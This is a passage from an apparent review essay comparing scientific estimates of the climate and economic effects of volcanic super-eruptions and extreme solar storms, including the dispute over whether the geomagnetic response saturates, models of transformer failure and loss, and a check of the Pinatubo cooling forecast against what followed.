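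*Aerosol size confines climate response to volcanic super-eruptions* (Timmreck, Graf and colleagues, 2010) also assumed 100 times Pinatubo's sulphur but used a model in which the particles could grow. Their radius peaked at about 1.1 micrometres a year after the eruption, and nearly all of them had fallen out by the fourth year. The planet cooled by 3.5 °C at most, about a third as much as in earlier studies, although some regions far from the sea cooled by 12 °C. The peak global cooling ranged from 3.1 to 3.8 °C across five simulations, depending on the state of the tropical Pacific when the volcano erupted.

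Their calculation also shows why small errors matter. At its peak, the particle layer reflected 63 watts of sunlight per square metre and trapped 45 watts of heat, for a net loss of 18 watts. If the layer had reflected 10% less sunlight, the net loss would have been 11.7 watts, or 35% less. In an earlier simulation with Pinatubo-sized particles, the layer reflected 135 watts and trapped 75, for a net loss of 60.

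Black and colleagues ran 42 simulations with a more detailed model of particle growth. They varied the season of the eruption, the height of the sulphur and the starting climate, and used two amounts of sulphur dioxide, 200 and 2,000 million tonnes. The planet cooled by 2.3 °C with the smaller amount and 4.1 °C with the larger. Ten times as much sulphur produced only 1.8 times as much cooling, which is about what a fourth-root relationship would give.

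If the cooling grew as the fourth root of the sulphur across the whole range of estimates, the 94-fold spread in sulphur would lead to only a threefold spread in cooling. Robock's results also roughly followed a fourth root, since 27 times as much sulphur about doubled the cooling. The two teams therefore disagree mainly about how much cooling a given amount of sulphur causes, and much less about how cooling changes with the amount.

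McGraw and colleagues then treated particle size as an unknown. They simulated eruptions with 28 combinations of sulphur and particle size, and for 2,000 million tonnes the results ranged from about 11 °C of cooling to 2 °C of warming. When they put the sulphur and particle size from earlier studies into their model, they got nearly the same cooling as those studies. They could not reproduce it with the sulphur alone, so differences in particle size probably explain most of the disagreement.

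To narrow the range, the team used the Samalas eruption, after which tree rings suggest that northern lands cooled by about 1.0 °C in summer. In the team's simulations, the particles needed a radius of between 0.86 and 1.22 micrometres to produce so little cooling. The team drew power-law curves through the values for Pinatubo and Samalas and extended them to larger eruptions. On the best-fitting curve, cooling peaks at about 200 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and then declines as sulphur increases. The team concluded that no eruption was likely to cool the planet by more than 1.5 °C, and that cooling of more than 5 °C was highly unlikely.

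| Study | Sulphur, compared with Pinatubo | Particle size | Peak global cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues, 2009, first model | 100 times | as after Pinatubo | 10 °C |
| Robock and colleagues, 2009, second model | 33–900 times | as after Pinatubo | 8–17 °C |
| Timmreck and colleagues, 2010 | 100 times | calculated, peak 1.1 micrometres | 3.5 °C |
| Black and colleagues, 2021 | about 10 and 100 times | calculated | 2.3 and 4.1 °C |
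| McGraw and colleagues, 2024 | up to 111 times | inferred from Pinatubo and Samalas | probably no more than 1.5 °C, warming possible |

The limit of 1.5 °C depends heavily on two eruptions, both much smaller than Toba. The middle of the range for Samalas's particle size is 1.04 micrometres, and fitting the power law to that and to Pinatubo's 0.55 gives k = ln(1.04/0.55) / ln(120/18), or about 0.34, slightly above the theoretical maximum of 1/3. When the team calculated particle growth directly, they got 1/4, and no model of this kind has produced particles of 2 micrometres. Trees may respond to a cold summer a year late, so tree rings could understate how much Samalas cooled the planet. If they do, its particles were smaller and the limit is too low.

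The warming is more doubtful. The team's main simulations did not account for large particles falling faster, and the team cautions that particles above 2 micrometres may not stay up long enough. Luis Millán, a NASA atmospheric scientist who was not involved in the study, told NASA that the next step should be a comprehensive comparison of models.

Estimates of the cooling from an eruption with about 100 times Pinatubo's sulphur range from 1.5 °C to 10 °C. This roughly sevenfold spread is slightly less than the ninefold spread in the estimated return period of supereruptions. The oldest estimate, 10 °C, can't be dismissed as out of date, because a 2020 study that did calculate particle growth still found more than 8 °C of cooling. If warming is possible, the range includes zero, and a ratio can no longer express the uncertainty.

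### What the records of Toba can rule out

Toba's ash spread as far as Africa, so researchers can find the layer it left and compare conditions before and after. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, examined mud from Lake Chala, near Mount Kilimanjaro. A dark layer settles in the wet seasons. In the cool dry season, wind and cooling stir up nutrients from deeper water, algae called diatoms bloom, and their shells form a light layer. Each pair of layers marks one year, like a tree ring.

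Hardly any light layers had formed in the 260 years before the eruption. Just above the ash is a light layer 1.2 millimetres thick and then a very thin dark one, signs of a cooler dry season followed by weak rains. The effect lasted less than two years.

The team reasoned that regional cooling of more than about 2 °C would have mixed the whole lake and left thick bands of mud. This did not happen, even during a later natural cold spell. Chemical signs of mixing after Toba reached only about a quarter of their range in the 450-year record. Assuming that these signs are roughly proportional to cooling, the team concluded that the region cooled by no more than 1 °C, and probably by about 0.5 °C at most.

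This is strong evidence against severe cooling in East Africa, but weaker evidence against severe cooling worldwide. In simulations by Black and colleagues, almost all of sub-Saharan Africa and India had less than a 5% chance of cooling by more than 4 °C in a year, even with the larger amount of sulphur. Europe, much of Asia and North America cooled far more. A mild result at Lake Chala would therefore not be surprising even if the planet had cooled by 4 °C.

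McGraw's team disagrees that sites in northern India and at Lake Malawi in East Africa were sheltered. In most of the team's simulations, conditions there changed at least as much as the global average. If they are right, mild conditions at those sites suggest mild conditions worldwide. The same mud can therefore support different conclusions about global cooling, depending on which climate model is right. Both teams found that cooling varied greatly from place to place, so a few sites are a poor guide to the whole planet.

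The Lake Chala record also shows that Toba erupted during the northern winter. That timing would have sent more of the particles over the northern hemisphere, where the large landmasses cool fastest. No comparable record from Europe or northern Asia, where Neanderthals and their relatives the Denisovans lived, contains Toba's ash.

Archaeologists have found that people continued to live in northern India and South Africa through the Toba eruption. This is evidence against an older theory that the eruption nearly wiped out humanity. Hawks reports in *The so-called Toba bottleneck simply didn't happen* that many genetic studies have also found no collapse in the human population at the time. But continued settlement does not show how many people died, since a group could lose many of its members and still leave stone tools a generation later. The survivors were also hunter-gatherers, so their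 survival is a poor guide to how modern society would fare.

### From cooling to harvests

A global average understates the danger to food, because land cools more than the ocean and much of the world's wheat and maize grows on the northern continents. With the larger amount of sulphur, Black and colleagues found cooling of more than 8 to 10 °C in parts of the interior of North America and Eurasia, about twice the global figure. Land in the southern hemisphere cooled only about a third as much as in the north, so farmers there might still have a harvest. Rainfall was also lower worldwide for about five years. In Timmreck and colleagues' simulations, the Indian summer monsoon failed for two years.

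Much smaller amounts of cooling have contributed to famines. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of how New Zealand could feed itself after a nuclear war, cites an estimate that the 1815 eruption of Tambora cooled the world's land by 1.9 °C in 1816. The cooling contributed to famines in parts of Europe, India and China. Tambora released about 55 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, less than a thirtieth of the amount used in most simulations of Toba. So even if supereruptions can cool the planet by only 1.5 °C, they could cause serious food shortages.

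Harvests also depend on light. Haze scatters sunlight onto leaves that would otherwise be in shade, and researchers found that photosynthesis in a North American forest increased after Pinatubo. McGraw's team mentions this as a reason to reconsider the threat to food. But in 2018 Jonathan Proctor and colleagues found that the change in light after Pinatubo, and after the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico, reduced yields of maize, soy, rice and wheat. The forest's gains under a thin haze are also poor evidence of how wheat would grow under the much thicker haze of a supereruption.

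Researchers can put a forecast of temperature, light and rain into a crop model, which calculates how plants grow. *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated* compared models with past summers in which the jet stream, a band of strong high-altitude wind, meandered widely and caused bad weather in several farming regions at once. The climate models simulated the winds accurately but mostly underestimated how severe the resulting weather was on the ground and how much it damaged crops. A supereruption would also damage harvests in many regions at once, and much more severely, so models may underestimate those losses too.

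Stored grain can make up for a small loss of harvest but not a large one, so hunger is not proportional to the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has stored a quarter of a year's harvest. If harvests then fall by 10% for two years, the total loss is 20% of one year's harvest, and the stores could cover it. If they fall by 30%, the total loss is 60%, and the world is short by 35% of a year's harvest, or about four months' supply. A threefold uncertainty in the harvest loss can therefore mean that predictions range from no overall shortage to a very large one.

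Even with enough food in total, people may go hungry if they cannot afford it or if governments stop exports, as several did with rice in 2007–08. Governments could reduce the shortage by diverting grain from animals to people. Climate models cannot predict these decisions, so descriptions of the harm differ far more than estimates of the cooling do. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* treats a supereruption as a possible threat to human existence, whereas McGraw's team thinks it may be much less dangerous than people have supposed.

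### What insurers have estimated

Insurers have estimated the losses from large eruptions, but mostly from eruptions smaller than a supereruption. The insurance market Lloyd's (2024) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled three levels of severity and found that the cost to the world economy over five years ranged from $1.3 trillion to $4.8 trillion, or 0.2% to 0.7% of world output. The worst case uses Tambora as its historical example and includes a volcanic winter, or years of cold caused by the eruption.

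*Counting the economic cost*, from Lloyd's, explains that the researchers looked at the volcanoes near 277 cities, the quality of each city's buildings and infrastructure, and how well its economy could recover. For the global figure, they assumed that a volcano in the United States erupts. They expected that the world economy would not fully recover from the worst case within five years, so the total leaves out later losses.

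The average loss, weighted by probability, is $1.6 trillion, close to the lowest of the three estimates because the milder eruptions are much more likely. Lloyd's multiplies this average by the chance of such an eruption to get an expected loss of $14 billion, which implies a chance of about 0.9%.

The mildest case uses Eyjafjallajökull as its example, but the modelled loss of $1.3 trillion is about 260 times the $5 billion the real eruption cost. The scenario assumes five centimetres of ash locally and physical damage in the United States, whereas the harm in 2010 came mostly from cancelled flights. The narrow range between the three cases therefore reflects the modellers' choice of scenarios, not the full uncertainty about what an eruption could cost.

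Ash from a supereruption would also cause damage, and could add to the cooling by making land more reflective, according to *No Place to Hide*. It would affect water and energy supplies as well as food, and the damage would depend on where the volcano was.

### Smaller eruptions near trade and cable routes

As in 2010, an eruption's location can matter more than its size. Mani and colleagues report estimates of the worldwide loss over five years from an eruption that rates 6 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index. The loss is up to $2.51 trillion for Merapi in Indonesia, counting only disrupted air routes, and up to $7.63 trillion for Mount Rainier in the north-western United States. The Rainier figure is higher than Lloyd's worst case for another Tambora, although Tambora was a step higher on the index. The studies made different assumptions, so the comparison does not show that a Rainier eruption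 would cost more than another Tambora.

The team identified seven places where important trade, transport or communication routes pass close to volcanoes capable of moderate eruptions (rated 3 to 6). In Taiwan, ash could close the port and cut power to TSMC, which makes over 90% of the most advanced computer chips. The Strait of Malacca carries about 40% of world trade past Indonesia's volcanoes. A volcanic tsunami in the Mediterranean could damage ports and cables and disrupt shipping through the Suez Canal. The other four are the area around Mount Paektu on the border of China and North Korea, the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines, the North Atlantic air routes, and the Pacific coast around Seattle.

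At least 17 undersea cables pass through the Luzon Strait. In 2006 an earthquake set off underwater landslides there that cut nine cables. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communications capacity, and the disruption affected financial markets. Eleven ships took 49 days to repair the cables. A volcano could set off similar landslides.

Mani and colleagues do not estimate how likely a disaster is at each place, so their list is better evidence of where harm could start than of how much harm to expect. But moderate eruptions are far more common than supereruptions, and people can do more to limit the harm from them. Governments and companies can add cables on other routes and find second suppliers of chips.

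## Solar superstorms: predicting the response of the Earth, the power grid and the economy

Solar storms do most of their harm by disrupting technology, as do the moderate eruptions near cable routes. To predict that harm, researchers have to trace a long chain of effects. The storm makes the Earth's magnetic field fluctuate, which creates an electric field in the ground. That field drives currents along power lines and into transformers, the machines that raise and lower the voltage. If transformers burn out or the grid shuts down, people lose power and businesses lose output.

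Estimates of the Earth's magnetic response differ by about a factor of two. Estimates of how long the power would stay off range from hours to years, which explains much of the disagreement about the economic cost.

### Whether the Earth's response levels off

The solar wind is the stream of charged particles that constantly flows from the Sun. It disturbs the Earth most when it is fast and its magnetic field points south, because that field can then connect with the Earth's own and let energy in. Physicists often combine the two into one measure of strength:

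E = v × B

Here v is the wind's speed, B is the southward part of its magnetic field, and E is an electric field in millivolts per metre. A wind of 800 kilometres per second with a southward field of 50 nanotesla gives 40 millivolts per metre.

When the solar wind is weak, magnetic activity on Earth rises in proportion to E. In a stronger wind it seems to rise more slowly, which physicists call saturation. Russell, Luhmann and Lu, in *Nonlinear response of the polar ionosphere*, studied the voltage across the upper atmosphere near the poles. This voltage is about 40 kilovolts in quiet times. It rises steadily with E to about 80 kilovolts, then increases only slightly. Even in large storms its peak seldom reaches 200 kilovolts. Physicists have proposed nearly a dozen explanations without agreeing on one, according to Physics Today's *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought* (2026).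 A real ceiling would limit the damage that even an extraordinary solar eruption could do.

In July 2026 Nithin Sivadas, a space physicist at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and his colleagues argued in Nature that the ceiling is a statistical illusion. Most measurements of the solar wind come from spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres closer to the Sun than the Earth is. According to the International Space Science Institute (ISSI) in Switzerland, the wind's travel time from there to the Earth is uncertain, sometimes by tens of minutes, and its speed, direction and magnetic structure change on the way. The time its effects then take to reach the polar atmosphere is also uncertain. These errors grow as the wind gets stronger.

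Random errors that make readings too high or too low don't cancel out at the extremes. Ordinary conditions are so much more common than extreme ones that many extreme readings are misreadings of ordinary conditions. The true value behind an extreme reading is therefore usually less extreme, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Earth's response always equals the strength of the wind that arrives. The strength is 10 for 2,000 hours and 20 for another 20 hours. The spacecraft gets 5% of the hours wrong, reading 20 for 10 or 10 for 20. It then reads 20 in 119 hours, of which 100 are misread ordinary hours and 19 are truly strong. The average response in those hours is:

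(100 × 10 + 19 × 20) / 119 ≈ 11.6

The Earth's response doubles when the solar wind doubles, but it seems to level off when compared with the spacecraft's readings. When the reading doubles from 10 to 20, the average response rises only from 10 to 11.6. The spacecraft has the same chance of misreading the wind in either case, but the wind is at 10 a hundred times as often as it is at 20, so most readings of 20 come from hours when the wind was really 10.

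The actual strength of the wind varies continuously. If both the strength and the measurement error follow lognormal distributions, the typical true strength T behind a reading M is:

T = m × (M/m)^b

Here m is the median strength, and b is the share of the variation in the readings (on a logarithmic scale) that comes from real differences in the wind. If b is 0.8, a reading of twice the median typically means a true strength of 1.7 times the median, and a reading of 32 times the median means a true strength of 16 times the median. The error is slight for ordinary winds but a factor of 2 for extreme ones, so a straight-line relationship looks like a curve that flattens.

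To estimate the real error, Sivadas's team used more than a million measurements from spacecraft much closer to the Earth. They corrected the distant readings and compared them with the polar cap index, a measure of magnetic activity near the poles. Before the correction, a solar wind of about 25 millivolts per metre corresponded to an index below 15. After it, the index rose in proportion to the wind, so a wind that strong could cause a storm nearly twice as intense as scientists had expected. Sivadas, Sibeck and colleagues (2026) suggest in a conference summary, *Extreme Geomagnetic Storms may have a Larger Impact than we realize*, that the effect might be more than twice what scientists had thought.

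The correction matters most for someone who starts by assuming a true strength for the solar wind, for example to work out what the worst possible solar wind would do. It does not change the strength of any past storm, because instruments on the ground measured those storms directly. It also does not mean that forecasts based on the distant spacecraft are too low on average. In the invented example, a reading of 20 still precedes an average response of 11.6.

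### What would settle the dispute

The US Geological Survey reached a different result in the same month. In *Interplanetary electric fields for extreme magnetic storms*, Love, Rigler and colleagues (2026) compared hourly solar wind measurements since the 1960s with the Dst index, which measures storm intensity. They found that storm intensity grows less than proportionally with the interplanetary electric field, E, and rejected a linear relationship with high confidence.

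They estimate that the cloud of July 2012, which had an E of 69.6 millivolts per metre, would have caused a storm of about 495 nanotesla (range 378 to 648) if it had hit the Earth. The 1,182 nanotesla calculated for the worst conditions is 2.4 times that estimate.

They also estimate that a storm like that of March 1989, at 594 nanotesla, typically goes with an E of only 54. This is a stronger storm with a weaker wind than in the figure for 2012, but both estimates can be right if wind and storm strength are only loosely related. The strongest winds then tend to come with less extreme storms, and vice versa, because of regression to the mean.

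This scatter makes it harder to interpret the rejection of a straight-line fit. Errors in the solar-wind readings bend the curve even if the Earth responds proportionally, unless the statistical model corrects for them. But a straight line for the polar cap index does not show that Dst, which mainly reflects a ring of current around the Earth, also responds proportionally.

In *On the Saturation (or Not) of Geomagnetic Indices*, Borovsky plotted several indices from 1995 to 2004 against one measure of the solar wind and found that only some levelled off as it increased. Dst did not level off, the polar cap index did slightly, and the widely used Kp index did strongly. An index of the currents that accompany auroras levelled off partly because the auroras move towards the equator in big storms, away from the ring of stations that measures them. A similar index from a larger network levelled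 off much less.

A fair test would compare spacecraft at different distances from the Earth, using the same index and the same measure of the wind. The levelling off should shrink as the measurements get closer to the Earth if measurement error causes it, and remain if a physical limit does. The analysis by Sivadas's team is a test of this kind and favours measurement error, but there are few measurements of very strong winds, and NASA expects more of them to help settle the question. Sarah Vines of the Southwest Research Institute told Physics Today that the physical explanations for saturation may still contain something relevant. Maria Walach, who worked on the Nature paper, said in Lancaster University's *Risks of solar storms may be underestimated warn researchers* that only time will tell what happens in a one-in-a-thousand-year storm.

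Sivadas's team expects an extreme solar wind to have a larger effect than scientists had assumed, and Love and colleagues expect a less extreme wind to be enough for a storm like that of 1859. They estimate that such a storm requires an electric field E of 95 millivolts per metre, with a range of 68 to 133. This is substantially lower than several earlier estimates, so winds capable of causing such a storm may be more frequent than scientists had thought.

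### From the magnetic field to the power line

Power grids respond to how fast the magnetic field changes at a particular place, whereas Dst describes a slower change averaged over four observatories. A storm's Dst is therefore an imperfect guide to its effect on a grid. During the storm of March 1989, the fastest change British instruments recorded was 1,100 nanotesla per minute. Instruments in southern Sweden had recorded about 2,700 during a weaker storm in 1982.

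*Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026) describes what a group of British experts considers a reasonable worst case for Britain. The Earth's magnetic field there would change by 5,000 nanotesla per minute, about a tenth of its normal strength, in a spike lasting one to five minutes. Such spikes affect areas a few hundred kilometres across at most, so different places would be hit at different times.

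Simulations suggest that worse is possible. In *Numerical simulations of the geospace response*, Welling, Love and colleagues (2021) modelled an ideally aimed eruption and found that the magnetic field changed by more than 30 nanotesla per second above 45° latitude and more than 290 at 65°. Sustained for a minute, these rates would change the field by 1,800 and 17,400 nanotesla, though such peaks may last only seconds.

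A changing magnetic field creates an electric field in the ground, and the field is stronger where the rock conducts electricity poorly. Bonner and Schultz (2017) cite estimates that a 100-year storm would produce between 5 and 20 volts per kilometre at high latitudes, depending on the ground. This fourfold range is wider than the range in dispute over saturation.

The current in a power line then follows from its length, direction and resistance:

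current = field × length × cos(angle) / resistance

The voltage along a power line depends on the angle between the line and the field. A field of 5 volts per kilometre produces 1,000 volts along a 200-kilometre line parallel to it. If the line, its transformers and their ground connections have a total resistance of 5 ohms, the current is 200 amperes. The field would drive no current through a line at right angles to it.

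A storm's effect on a place therefore depends on more than latitude. Hapgood and his co-authors report a calculation that the largest currents in Britain during the 1989 storm flowed at the eastern and western edges of southern England and Wales, including East Anglia and Cornwall, about 500 kilometres apart.

### Nine hours or several years without power

Engineers design transformers for alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. The current from a solar storm changes over periods of ten seconds to many minutes, so it is almost steady by comparison. It magnetises the iron core in one direction, so that during half of each cycle the core reaches the limit of how strongly it can be magnetised. The transformer then heats up, distorts the current passing through it and draws much more reactive power, which the grid needs to hold its voltage steady.

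The electric currents that a solar storm drives through transformers can cause a blackout in two ways. If many transformers draw extra reactive power at once, the voltage collapses and the grid shuts down with most of its equipment intact. Operators can then restart it within hours or days. But if the currents flow for long enough to burn the insulation inside many transformers, power companies have to replace them. Hapgood and colleagues estimate that replacing one takes one to two months if there is a spare elsewhere in Britain, and much longer if the company has to order a new one. Britain now keeps more spares for this reason.

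The storm of March 1989 caused a blackout and damaged equipment. In Quebec, protective equipment disconnected parts of the grid, which then collapsed and left six million people without power for about nine hours. Oughton, Renton and colleagues (2025) put the damage to equipment at $6.5 million in *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions*, a New Zealand study that also reviews earlier estimates. The same storm seriously damaged a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, according to Bonner and Schultz.

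In October 2003 another series of storms cut power to about 50,000 customers in Malmö, Sweden, for about an hour. Transformers also failed in South Africa, which surprised engineers who had assumed that a country so far from the poles was safe.

Experts disagree about whether an extreme storm would mainly destroy equipment or cause voltage collapse. The US National Research Council estimated in 2008 that the damage could exceed a trillion dollars and take a decade to repair. Damage on that scale would require large-scale destruction of equipment. In 2012 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, considered voltage collapse more likely. A collapse can protect transformers by disconnecting them before they overheat. In a 2025 review, Oughton and his co-authors find shorter outages more plausible because operators or automatic equipment would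 probably take transformers out of service in time.

Past storms support that view, since the blackouts they caused lasted hours. But the storms that caused the Quebec and Malmö blackouts were weaker than those of 1859 and 1921, and no storm as strong as those two has struck a modern grid.

The storm of May 2024 did no damage to Britain's grid, but it heated the upper atmosphere, which increased the drag on satellites in low orbits and made collision risk harder to judge. Hapgood and colleagues place the storm at the low end of the top category on the official five-step scale. In *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024) calculated that the electric field in the ground in the United States peaked at about 12 volts per kilometre during the storm, and that the peak in a 100-year storm would be about 25. Britain's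 experience in 2024 is therefore good evidence about storms of that size, but not about storms twice as strong.

### A model of the whole chain

Most earlier studies covered only some of the steps from the magnetic field to lost economic output, or assumed a blackout of a certain size and calculated its cost. The model by Oughton and Bor's team, published in AGU Advances in 2026, calculates every step for the United States.

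The team took 39 years of magnetic records, calculated the strongest electric field that each storm produced at each site, and fitted a lognormal distribution to the results. They used the distribution to estimate the fields that occur once in 100, 150, 200 and 250 years. All four estimates extrapolate beyond the record, and the longest return period is more than six times the record's length. The team then applied the fields to a map of the American grid with 10,464 substations and 16,256 power lines, and calculated the current in each transformer.

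The next step turns the current into a chance of failure:

P(failure) = Φ((ln I − ln 75) / β)

I is the current in amperes in each of the transformer's three phases, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. β controls how sharply the risk of failure rises with current, and the team varied it between 0.25 and 0.50. At 75 amperes the chance of failure is 50% for any value of β.

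The predicted chance of failure is very sensitive to the current. The team allowed for the calculated current to be 40% too high or too low. With β at 0.375, the middle of its range, a current 40% below 75 amperes gives a 9% chance of failure, and a current 40% above it gives 82%. The team also lowered the threshold for older transformers by up to 40%. They ran the model thousands of times with different values for unknowns such as the type and age of each transformer.

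Finally, they assumed that each failed substation cuts off the people and businesses nearest to it, and added the losses of firms elsewhere that supply them. Economists call this input-output analysis. If making a dollar's worth of goods takes 40 cents' worth of supplies, a lost dollar of sales costs suppliers 40 cents and their own suppliers 16 cents, and so on:

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

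For a 100-year storm, the model estimates that 4.1 million people would be without power and that the total loss would be $1.45 billion a day, of which $0.76 billion is direct. For a 250-year storm, it estimates 5.7 million people and $2.04 billion a day, with a 95% interval of $1.86 billion to $2.22 billion. The rarer storm costs about 41% more per day, so in this model uncertainty about the return period has only a modest effect on the daily loss.

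The interval is narrow because it includes only uncertainty about the model's inputs. The team acknowledges that the interval leaves out much of the uncertainty about the storm, the grid and society, and that the model covers only overheating in transformers. The model omits voltage collapse, failures that spread through the grid, and the cost and duration of repairs. The team therefore regards its results as generally a lower bound.

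Two assumptions push the estimate upward. The model assumes that half of transformers fail or have their protective equipment malfunction at 75 amperes, the level above which NERC's standard requires engineers to check a transformer for overheating. A transformer that needs checking may well survive. The model also assumes that every site experiences its worst field at the same moment, although a real storm would peak at different times in different places. The true daily loss may still be much higher than $2 billion, but the model does not establish that it is.

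The team checked the calculated currents against measurements from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, during the storm of May 2024. One of their measures was prediction efficiency:

PE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the measured average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The scores ranged from 0.48 down to −15.86, so at the worst site the model's squared error was nearly 17 times the error from always predicting the average. The model did better at reproducing the slow variations that heat transformers most, and errors at single sites may partly cancel in a national total. But the measurements cover only one region and one storm.

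### From millions to trillions of dollars

Published estimates of the loss from a solar storm range from $130 million to $3.4 trillion. The lowest, by Ishii and colleagues, is Japan's loss per day from disrupted electricity, navigation and radio. The highest, by Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues, is the loss to the world economy in the year after a storm on the scale of the one in 1989, assuming that grids in North America, Europe and East Asia lost about 10% of their capacity. The 1989 storm caused a blackout in Quebec, and estimates of its cost run from $13 million to a few hundred million dollars, depending on whether they include losses to businesses and households.

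Other studies have assumed outages of different sizes. A 2017 study led by Edward Oughton considered blackouts affecting between 8% and 66% of the American population. Eastwood and colleagues modelled a storm over western Europe and its effects on the region's trading partners, and the consultancy PwC estimated the cost of a three-day blackout in major European cities. Lloyd's assumed long outages on the US East Coast.

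| Estimate | Area | Time covered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishii and colleagues, 2021 | Japan | one day | $130–160 million |
| Oughton and colleagues, 250-year storm | United States | one day | $2.04 billion |
| Oughton and colleagues, 2017, worst case | United States | one day | $41.5 billion, plus $7 billion abroad |
| PwC, 2016 | major European cities | three days | €5.7 billion |
| Eastwood and colleagues, 2018 | western Europe | one storm | $10.2 billion, plus $866 billion to $1.2 trillion abroad |
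| Lloyd's, 2013 | US East Coast | a long outage | $0.6–2.6 trillion |
| National Research Council, 2008 | not limited to one region | up to ten years of repairs | more than $1 trillion |
| Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues, 2014 | world | one year | $2.4–3.4 trillion |

The highest figure is about 26,000 times the lowest, but the lowest covers one day in Japan and the highest covers a year across the world. Spread over 365 days, $3.4 trillion is about $9.3 billion a day, less than a fifth of the worst daily loss in the 2017 study ($48.5 billion, including losses abroad). The largest total therefore comes mainly from the length of the disruption.

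Economists agree much more closely on what a day without power costs each person. Dividing the losses in the 2017 study by the number of people affected gives roughly $190 to $240 per person per day. The newer model gives about $360, partly because prices and output have risen.

A different method gives a similar range. Economists often value undelivered electricity at $5,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. Americans use about 33 kilowatt-hours per person per day, including use by businesses, so a day without power would cost $165 to $495 per person. The August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, which was not caused by a solar storm, cost an estimated $4–10 billion, or $80 to $200 for each of the roughly 50 million people affected. Most of them lost power for a day or two.

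The two American studies differ mostly in how many people lose power. The worst case in the 2017 study cuts power to about 38 times as many people as the 250-year storm in the newer one. The 2017 study assumed the size of its blackouts, while the newer one calculated it but left out the kind of voltage collapse that blacked out Quebec.

Eastwood and colleagues estimate a modest direct loss but a loss abroad 85 to 119 times as large, so the length of the outage doesn't explain their estimate. In the 2017 study's worst case, the loss abroad is only about a sixth of the domestic loss. The two studies disagree greatly about how far the damage would spread through trade, and there has been no large storm-related blackout in recent decades to check them against.

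Multiplying a daily loss by the length of an outage can also mislead. Input-output analysis assumes that firms cannot switch suppliers or move work elsewhere, which is roughly true for a few days but not for months. Oughton and his co-authors note in their 2025 review that a study of a hypothetical two-week blackout in the San Francisco Bay Area, using a method that allows for such changes, found smaller losses. But a city without electricity for months would also struggle to supply water, food and medical care, and none of the figures in the table includes a value for deaths.

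How long a blackout lasts after an extreme solar storm depends mainly on how many transformers the storm destroys and how many spares are available. Researchers could predict the blackout's length better if they knew each transformer's type, age and grounding, and which ones have devices that block the currents the storm induces. American power companies hold much of this information, but they do not publish it, and national security rules often restrict its release.

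## Predictions of consequences that were later checked

Scientists have published predictions about the consequences of some events and then seen what happened. Four examples are the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, the Kuwait oil fires of the same year, the Covid-19 pandemic, and the 2022 eruption of the Hunga volcano. Nobody can yet check the forecasts of what a supereruption or an extreme solar storm would do to a modern society.

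To compare predictions about such different things, we can express skill as a score, in much the same way as prediction efficiency:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

The score is negative if the forecast does worse than the baseline.

### Pinatubo, 1991

Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, and by September measurements showed that it had put an unusually large amount of haze into the stratosphere. James Hansen's team at NASA estimated that this haze would disturb the Earth's energy balance about 1.7 times as much as El Chichón's had in 1982, and put the estimate into a climate model it had already used to project greenhouse warming. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) forecast a dramatic but temporary break in global warming, in which the planet would cool by about half a degree, but too late to stop 1991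 from being one of the warmest years on record.

The model was the kind that scientists used to predict global warming, so the forecast also tested those predictions. In June 1992, before the outcome was known, Hansen called it "an acid test" in The Christian Science Monitor's *`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*. When the temperature reports for 1992 came in, the journal Science ran the news under the headline *Pinatubo global cooling on target*.

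The forecast was close, but *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Sato, Ruedy and colleagues, 1996), a follow-up by Hansen's own team, found that the surface had cooled somewhat less than the model predicted. If the actual cooling was 0.4 °C and the forecast was 0.5 °C, the forecast's skill compared with a baseline of no change was 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 0.75.

Past eruptions provide a baseline that is harder to beat. The team calculated that the planet cooled by an average of about 0.25 °C, give or take 0.1, after the five eruptions since 1880 that produced the most haze. Against a forecast of 0.25 °C, the model's skill falls to 1 − 0.1/0.15, or about a third. If the planet cooled by only 0.3 °C after Pinatubo, the skill would be negative. That is possible, because the University of Leeds' *International report reveals atmospheric impact of Hunga eruption* gives a range of a quarter to half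 a degree for Pinatubo. The comparison somewhat favors the average, because Pinatubo is one of the five eruptions in it.

The model did worse on details. It correctly predicted that the stratosphere would warm by a few degrees, but the warming lasted much longer than predicted. The team had assumed that the particles would shrink to about half a micrometre within six months, as they had at the one place where scientists measured them after El Chichón. Pinatubo's particles instead grew for about a year, and large particles trap more heat. The northern winters of 1992 and 1993 were also about 0.4 °C warmer than the model predicted, mostly because of warmth over Asia and North America. Changes in the winds, El Niño or ordinary variation could each explain this.

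Pinatubo also damaged the ozone layer. According to *FIRE and MUD*, the US Geological Survey's volume on the eruption, ozone at middle latitudes fell to its lowest recorded level in 1992–93. David Hofmann and Susan Solomon had described in 1989, after studying El Chichón, how volcanic particles help chlorine from refrigerants and other industrial gases destroy ozone.

Hansen's team had the advantage of knowing the mechanism and having measurements of the haze before it made the forecast. It also had to predict only one global average, which could be checked within 18 months.

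### The Kuwait oil fires, 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and threatened to set fire to all 363 productive Kuwaiti oil wells. Scientists disagreed widely about what the smoke would do. The possibilities raised at a conference in Geneva that November included a nuclear winter, "super-acid rain" and global warming, according to Husain's *Kuwaiti oil fires*.

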